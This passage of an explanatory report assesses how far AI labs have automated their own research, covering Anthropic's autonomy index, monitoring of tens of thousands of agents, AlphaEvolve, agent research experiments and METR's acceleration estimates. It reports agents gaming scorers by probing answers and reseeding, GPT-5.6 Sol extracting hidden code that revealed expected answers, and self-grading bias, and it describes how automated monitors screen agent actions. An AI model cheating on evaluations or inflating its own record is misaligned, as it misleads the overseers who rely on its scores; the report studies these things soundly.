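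The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about 65% was at AL3 and less than 10% was at the three lowest levels. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The 90% includes the 26%, though the two figures could seem separate in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, where Ghaffary reports that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of the work.

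Anthropic's 90% also differs from Aschenbrenner's. He described a nearly automated researcher as one that can do more than 90% of the job, whereas most of Anthropic's 90% is work in which a person closely directs Claude and combines the pieces. The 26% at AL4 is closer to what he meant, although a person supervises that work too.

The rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months may overstate how much Claude improved, because a task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches AL4. If Claude had been doing just under "most" of many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved many of them to AL4 at once. The index could also stay flat while Claude improved quickly at tasks well below AL4.

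The weights matter as well. Suppose that a lab has 100 tasks, all led by people, and its agents take on 35 small clean-up jobs that nobody had time for. If every task has the same weight, AI now leads

$$\frac{35}{135} \approx 26\%$$

of the work, although people haven't handed over any of their old tasks. If each clean-up job gets a tenth of the weight of an ordinary task, the share is about 3%. Anthropic's staff do use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped, so part of the real 26% probably comes from new work.

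Records also miss some of what people do. A researcher who abandons an idea on the walk home may never record the decision. If 15% of all the work was done by people and not recorded, Claude's share of the total would fall to 22%. Choosing what to work on is especially likely to go unrecorded, and Anthropic says people are still ahead at it.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Claude might give itself too much credit or misread the records, since a message saying "Claude sorted out the data problem" doesn't show whether a person spent the morning telling it how.

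Small errors could inflate the figure, as they could with OpenAI's classifier. If 20% of the work is really at AL4 and 70% at AL3, but Claude rates a tenth of the AL3 work a level too high and a twentieth of the AL4 work too low, the index would be 26%.

The February figure offers some reassurance, though. The index showed less than 1% of the work at AL4 then, so if half the work was at AL3, Claude can't have mistakenly rated more than 2% of that half as AL4. If it judged August by the same standard, most of the rise is real.

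However, its standard may have slipped since February. By August, agents were doing more of the work and probably writing more of the records, and an agent's account of its own work may leave out how much help it had. More of the AL3 tasks were probably close to AL4, which makes them harder to classify. A different version of Claude might also separate the two levels differently, so it would be best to use one version to rate every month.

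People could estimate the AL4 share to within about 4 percentage points from a random sample of 400 tasks. They would need to talk to whoever did the work, because otherwise they would rely on the same incomplete records as Claude.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It says they will monitor measurements like the index. It also plans to publish the figures regularly, but the August figures appear to be the latest.

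METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is mostly about the pace of progress, but it also sheds some light on who was doing the work. METR saw figures on code output, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

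This is consistent with the index, in which most work is at AL3 and none is at AL5. It is only a partial check, because METR was repeating what Anthropic had told it, and METR's public summary of the data it saw doesn't mention rerating the index's tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take more of the report on trust.

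### What supervision means with 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. That month, the company analysed more than a billion decisions made by its research and engineering agents. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds, day and night.

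People can't approve a billion decisions, so Anthropic has an automated monitor check every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or around 700 a day. A separate system checks completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees perhaps one in every one to two million transcripts through this route.

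These systems look for dangerous behaviour. The people who asked for an experiment still have to judge whether it made sense. If 3,000 employees (an illustrative number) shared the 30,000 agents equally, each would oversee ten and could give each agent 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. An agent watching a training run and one designing an experiment could both be rated AL4, but 48 minutes might be plenty for the first and would be very little for the second, especially if its mistakes are hard to spot.

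Anthropic also reported how it used its computing power during one week in July. Safety work received about 12% of the computing power for AI R&D driven by AI, compared with about 6% for all AI R&D. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and points out that some safety research needs expertise more than computing power.

### Google

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later reported that the share had reached 50% and, in 2026, 75%.

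These percentages cover the whole company. Most of Google's engineers work on products such as Search, Maps and Android, so Google could reach 75% even if the people who train its Gemini models used AI much less than that, or much more. The percentages also depend on how Google counts. In June 2024, four months before Pichai's statement, Google's researchers reported that AI already completed half of the characters in its code. They compared the suggestions engineers accepted with what engineers typed by hand. Google can't have halved its use of AI in four months, so the two figures must have measured different things.

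AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is better evidence about AI research. An engineer gives it a program and a way to score the program automatically. Gemini suggests changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go back to Gemini for more changes. This can continue for thousands of rounds without anyone stepping in.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a small but heavily used piece of code for training Gemini. The new version ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total saving was smaller because speeding up one part of a process saves time only on that part (Amdahl's law). Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this code must have accounted for only about 5% of the original training time.

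A 1% saving is a small amount of progress, though it is worth a lot of money to a company that trains models as large as Gemini. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they gain 1% in a little over three days. AlphaEvolve would have to find about a hundred improvements of this size to match one year of normal progress, and researchers would have to write a suitable scoring test for each.

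AlphaEvolve also found a way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. It also removed unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit in a future version of the TPU, the chip Google uses to train its models. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still worked. Standard chip-design software independently found the same saving, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

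On Epoch AI's scale, AlphaEvolve looks like AL4 for some narrow tasks. People choose the problem, define success and decide whether to use the answer, and AI does nearly everything in between. AlphaEvolve works best when a computer can score attempts quickly. It would be much harder to use it to decide whether a lab should devote three months of its computing power to a new training method, because nobody has a quick test for that.

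Google hasn't published anything like Anthropic's index. These projects show that Google's models help to train and run later ones, but they are successes that Google chose to describe, and they don't show how much of its other research is done by AI.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Meta doesn't appear to have published a figure showing whether AI now writes most of the code for its AI development, as Zuckerberg had predicted. His July 2026 remark about slow progress suggests that he had become less confident, but it isn't a measurement, and agents could have improved a great deal and still fallen short of his high expectations. The remark deserves some weight, though, because executives at AI companies rarely volunteer that the technology is behind schedule.

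Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Among the heaviest users of AI tools, she said, it had risen 80% in a year. AI may not explain all of that larger rise, since ambitious engineers might adopt new tools sooner and would probably have improved anyway. Like Google's figures, these cover engineers in general, most of whom don't work on frontier models.

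xAI doesn't seem to publish any regular measure of how much of its research AI does. Among the Chinese labs, MiniMax has been unusually specific. When it released its M2.7 model in March 2026, it said the model could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of a researcher on its reinforcement-learning team, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. A researcher would discuss an idea with the model, which then prepared data, launched the experiment, read the logs and fixed bugs. The estimate is for one kind of work in one team, and it came with the launch of a product.

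Other Chinese labs mostly describe AI's part in their research without giving figures. In its 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot AI explains how it used AI to create examples of agents using software tools, and how the model learned partly by grading its own answers. AI clearly did useful work on the model, but readers can't tell how much work people did. Labs that publish little may use AI just as heavily as Anthropic does.

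### Why these figures don't make a league table

The table puts the main figures side by side, with one of OpenAI's for comparison.

| Company | Figure | Work it covers | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Code that went into production | Software that traces lines to Claude |
| Anthropic | 76% success on open-ended tasks (May 2026) | Staff sessions with Claude Code | Claude |
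| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI R&D (August 2026) | Tasks found in work records | Claude |
| OpenAI | 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks completed without help (October 2026) | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | An AI classifier |
| Google | AI generated 75% of new code (2026) | The whole company | Not stated; engineers approve the code |
| Meta | Output per engineer up 30% since early 2025 (January 2026) | Engineers in general | Not stated |
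| MiniMax | AI could handle 30% to 50% of a workflow (March 2026) | One research team | The company's own estimate |

The five-point gap between Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75%, the two figures that look most alike, could come entirely from differences in how the code is counted and in the companies themselves. Anthropic counts lines that it can trace to Claude in a company built around one family of models, while Google's figure covers a far larger company with many older products. Code is also only part of AI research. A lab where AI wrote 75% of the code could easily have automated more of its research than one where AI wrote 80%, if it also let AI design the experiments.

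Counting agents isn't a much better measure. OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, equivalent to 1.9 agents per researcher running around the clock. At that rate, a lab would need nearly 16,000 researchers to keep 30,000 agents running constantly. Anthropic presumably has far fewer, so either its staff run many more agents each or the two companies count agents differently. For example, one of them might count every helper that an agent starts, or include agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish.

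Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable measurements but recognises that the labs have no standard method. Epoch AI's task list could provide a common starting point. The labs would also have to agree on how to weight the tasks and let the same outside judges rate a sample from each company. This would require showing the judges some of the labs' most valuable secrets.

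## Can AI agents carry out a whole research project?

AI agents can do most of a research project alone once people have chosen the problem and written a program that scores the answers. They have done much worse on open-ended questions, where they must also work out what counts as a good answer.

The labs' figures on their own staff can't distinguish between these two situations, because researchers choose what to delegate and step in when an agent gets stuck. In an experiment, the agent's task and the amount of help it got are known.

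### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new model the same tightly specified task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

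The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how slow the code was to begin with, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. If the starting code uses only 1.5% of a chip's capacity, a 52-fold speed-up raises that to 78%. Code that already uses 40% could become at most 2.5 times as fast by using the chip more fully, however capable the AI is. Anthropic gives a similar warning and considers the comparison between models more informative. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because it doesn't show how much a skilled researcher would speed up the code in a week.

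METR tried a similar task on code with much less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers have made 82 recorded improvements that cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models start from the 78th record and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made the code about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise.

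METR estimates that the volunteers worked about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It used this to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The highest was $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of a person's time. Above that budget, people achieved more for the same money. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original.

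A bigger search may do better. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported in May 2026 that its agents had beaten a human baseline on the speedrun, according to a survey of such tests by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In the training-code test, Claude knows roughly what kind of change will help. Agents had more freedom in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The paper studied a small version of the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had faced, which is how people can train AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one and makes many mistakes, and the stronger model has to end up better than the weak one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people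 would prefer.

The score was the "performance gap recovered". If $W$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $C$ is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and $S$ is its accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher, then

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers, a method that recovers 23% of the gap gets the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% gets it to 79.4%.

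Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents came up with ideas, tested them and shared what they learned on a forum. One of their simpler ideas, which recovered 68% on its own, was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples that its teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

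The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them ways to cheat. Some changed their answer to one question, checked whether their score went up, and so discovered the right answer. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so they tried two of the agents' methods on new maths and coding data, allowing only changes to the settings. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on maths.

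People still chose the problem, wrote the scoring system and gave each agent a different rough starting direction. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few approaches and recovered less of the gap.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but here it gained only 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. It relies on the strong model's initial preferences between answers, which were too weak on the production data to help. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring these preferences and suspect it was a poor one, so the method might still work. But a lab's research also includes getting ideas to work on full-sized models, which the agents' 97% doesn't measure.

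### Fixing ten known faults

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten more practical problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each was a known fault in how models behave, such as deception or sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model.

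The agents read the literature, wrote up each method before testing it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The researchers disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. Methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

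Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 a person earned for a full eight hours on one idea.

However, the people never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't improve them, while an agent that scored zero could find out why and try again. This mattered a lot because a method that fixed two benchmarks but did nothing for a third scored zero overall. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

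The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the luckiest would score about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI.

They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found little difference. In April, human directions had helped a lot. The August agents used a newer model and started from a survey of published methods, which may have given them enough variety. The comparison suggests that these agents didn't need a person to choose an idea for them. It doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because the methods in the survey were largely human work.

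An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

Finally, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This result is more encouraging for real models than the April attempt, but Sonnet 5 chose its examples by their results on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well it did.

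All ten faults already had good benchmarks because people had noticed them and worked out how to measure them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such measure. In such research, agents could produce work that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### Choosing the next step

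Without a score to guide it, an agent has to judge which direction looks promising. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability on records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

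Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The improvement, about 17 moments, is probably real but hard to measure precisely.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Similarly, a chess program tested only on positions where a grandmaster blundered would often find a better move, even if it were the weaker player.

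Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share $p$ of a researcher's decisions were like the first group and the rest like the second, the model would win

$$0.64p + 0.20(1 - p)$$

of the time. With one bad decision in ten, that is about 24%. To win half the time, the model would need the researcher to go wrong in about 68% of decisions. This is only a rough guide, since most decisions are probably neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The 20% may also understate Claude's judgement, because a model that suggested the same strong move as the researcher could hardly win.

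### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' judgement over a whole project. They found two research teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked authors from the original team to review what it wrote.

One question was whether researchers could separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other was how to detect, before the correct answers were available, that a model that makes predictions from tables of data had become less accurate on new data.

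The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for chips. They did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents. This was better than expected, as nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

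On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. They thought that the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but that the agents gave up on them too quickly. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The alarm agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, dropped them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no alarm of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

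The agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that labs could use AI reviewers to train agents to do better research, since the reviewers seemed to identify the problems. But they add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate.

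Two failures can't show that agents always fail, because agents that could answer 30% of such questions well would still fail on both about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the test doesn't show how a person would have done. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

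The records of what the agents did are more persuasive than the scores. One agent had four days and most of its money left, so a lack of time didn't keep it from trying a seventh approach. Many of the same problems appeared when the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a real dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for developing the best one.

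AI-written papers have done better in blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Another company, Intology, had a paper accepted at a leading language-technology conference, with people helping prepare the manuscript. But a company can generate papers cheaply, submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Conference decisions are also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

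### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI R&D. METR also didn't believe the model met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

METR meant to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats cases of cheating.

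| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. It based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark results that OpenAI shared, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but METR didn't watch the model try to automate a lab's research and fail. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

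A model that falls well short of full automation can still save a lab a lot of work. As Kirgis and colleagues note, OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Labs have since released stronger models, so METR's judgement may not apply to the best systems of late 2026.

### What agents can and can't yet do

The table sorts the results by Epoch AI's six phases of research.

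| Phase | What agents managed | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Proposed sensible first ideas | People chose every problem; agents gave up on good directions too early |
| Design | Invented effective training methods when they had a score to improve | Used small or artificial datasets on open questions |
| Build | Wrote and repaired nearly all the code | Gained only 1% to 1.5% on code that experts had already improved |
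| Run | Ran hundreds of experiments | Managed time and money badly |
| Analyse | Learned from scores and improved their methods | Drew sweeping conclusions from weak evidence; sometimes cheated to raise a score |
| Communicate | Produced complete papers | Wrote dense papers that broke the conference's page limit |

In tests, AI agents have come closest to automating the work of building and running experiments. They can also design experiments and interpret results if they get quick, automated feedback on whether they are making progress. Nobody has shown in these tests that an agent can choose an important problem or reliably recognise when a whole project needs a new approach.

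How much this holds back a lab depends on how many of its problems have a good automatic score. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing such scores. They also question whether research taste matters much if agents can try many approaches with little time and compute. That seems plausible for a method that takes half an hour to train on one chip, but much less so for a three-month training run, which a lab can't repeat 150 times.

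## Is AI progress speeding up as a result?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI probably accounts for much of the gain. But across all companies, the best released models have followed roughly the same trend since 2024. No one has shown that the speed-up at Anthropic can sustain itself, as an intelligence explosion would require.

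Staff at Anthropic report much bigger gains in their own output than its models' scores show, partly because people overestimate how much AI helps them. But even if a reported fourfold gain in output were accurate, AI progress could have sped up by much less.

### What researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic asked research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The 130 people who answered typically said about four times as much. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company estimated that this had sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought that a doubling would take about ten times as much uplift, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, that power must be about 0.19, because $40^{0.19} \approx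 2$. A fourfold uplift then gives

$$4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

so research would go about 1.3 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's response to the poll, doubted that staff were really four times as productive. Taken strictly, the figure would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt guessed that the speedup was 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If he had believed it was fourfold, he would have shortened his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

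He suspected that people were mixing up different kinds of uplift. For example, a researcher might ask Claude for twenty charts of an experiment when by hand she would have drawn only the two that mattered. Drawing all twenty by hand would take ten times as long as drawing two, so she might report a tenfold gain, even though the other eighteen were worth very little. Anthropic asked only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which reduces this problem, but extra charts within such a project would still count toward the reported gain.

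Anthropic gave more detail in the card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The survey was an informal, opt-in Slack poll, and the company didn't expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable, especially as staff had moved into different kinds of work. People chose from a fixed list of answers, and the question used a gain of 1.25 times as its example, which could have lowered the answers. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, which would have raised the answers.

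METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found other problems in an earlier survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model posed very little risk of automating research. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%" within three months, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey also told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a risk level in or out, and Anthropic followed up only with the five whose first answers implied a higher risk.

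These flaws would tend to make AI look weaker than it is, so they can't explain a fourfold gain that seems too high. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence. It added that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR's broader doubt about both surveys is whether people can judge how much AI changes their work. This doubt came from its own trials with software developers. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

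Those developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them 0.84 times as fast. They were too optimistic by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would really be 2.7-fold. (The tools of early 2025 were much weaker, and nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk since.)

In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up with newer tools. Returning developers needed about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed about 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The true gain may have been larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these probably included some of the tasks where it helped most. The results suggest that AI was no longer slowing these developers down. They don't support anything near a fourfold gain,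 but the follow-up ended before Mythos Preview existed.

Anthropic's staff have since reported even larger productivity gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to its most capable internal model in autumn 2026 thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures also came from informal Slack polls and interviews. The doubling may be more reliable than either figure, since staff who exaggerated by the same factor both times would still get the ratio right.

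### Faster progress in the models

Test scores measure progress without relying on how productive people feel. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index among available models has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the dates compared. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Neither figure suggests that the pace of progress has doubled.

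Anthropic also keeps a version of the index that includes some of its own benchmarks. In April 2026, this version appeared to show a sudden acceleration. Anthropic fitted the scores with a line that could change slope at one chosen model. With the change at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the change at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose more than fourfold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The larger estimate depended heavily on a single model, Mythos Preview.

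Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research, not help from AI, had produced the gains it could identify. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving.

Naam rescaled the Mythos Preview score to match Epoch AI's index. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, without speeding up the frontier as a whole. Greenblatt disputed whether the rescaling was meaningful. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

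By November, METR had several more months of scores, including some from unreleased models that finished training between July and October. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), almost exactly Anthropic's lower estimate from April. So Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have been a one-off jump, although the fourfold pace didn't last.

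Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped at Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The strongest evidence against this comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test for themselves.

The result also depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Catching up could produce a similar pattern, because a company that starts behind and ends ahead must improve faster than the frontier for a while.

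Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

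Anthropic didn't pay METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, so METR's findings are the best outside evidence available. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also accepted that Anthropic's redactions made the work harder to check.

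The public trend may lag behind progress inside the labs. If a lab doubled its pace from 15 points a year to 30, its best model after two months would be only 2.5 points ahead of the old trend, which is less than the width of the interval Epoch AI gives for o1's score. If the lab then took four months to release the model, outsiders would not see even that small gain until at least six months after the speedup began.

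### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still has a threshold for a doubled pace of progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes the doubling or expects it, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic compares the pace with both the progress it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

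A doubling of the pace of progress meets the threshold only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The continuing trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's public position changed over about three months. The table gives its statements alongside METR's.

| Document | Estimated pace compared with before | Threshold met? |
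|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Faster, but by less than 2 times | No |
| METR on the private version of that report | 1.97 times, on one leading indicator | Plausible by 15 July |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | No |
| A later card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 times | No model designated |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | About 2 times | No formal verdict |
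| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November 2026 | Not stated | Not by this model, with some uncertainty |
| Anthropic's share-sale filing, 10 November 2026 | Not stated | Yes, based on expected future models |

The August figures were close to the threshold of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's interval was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

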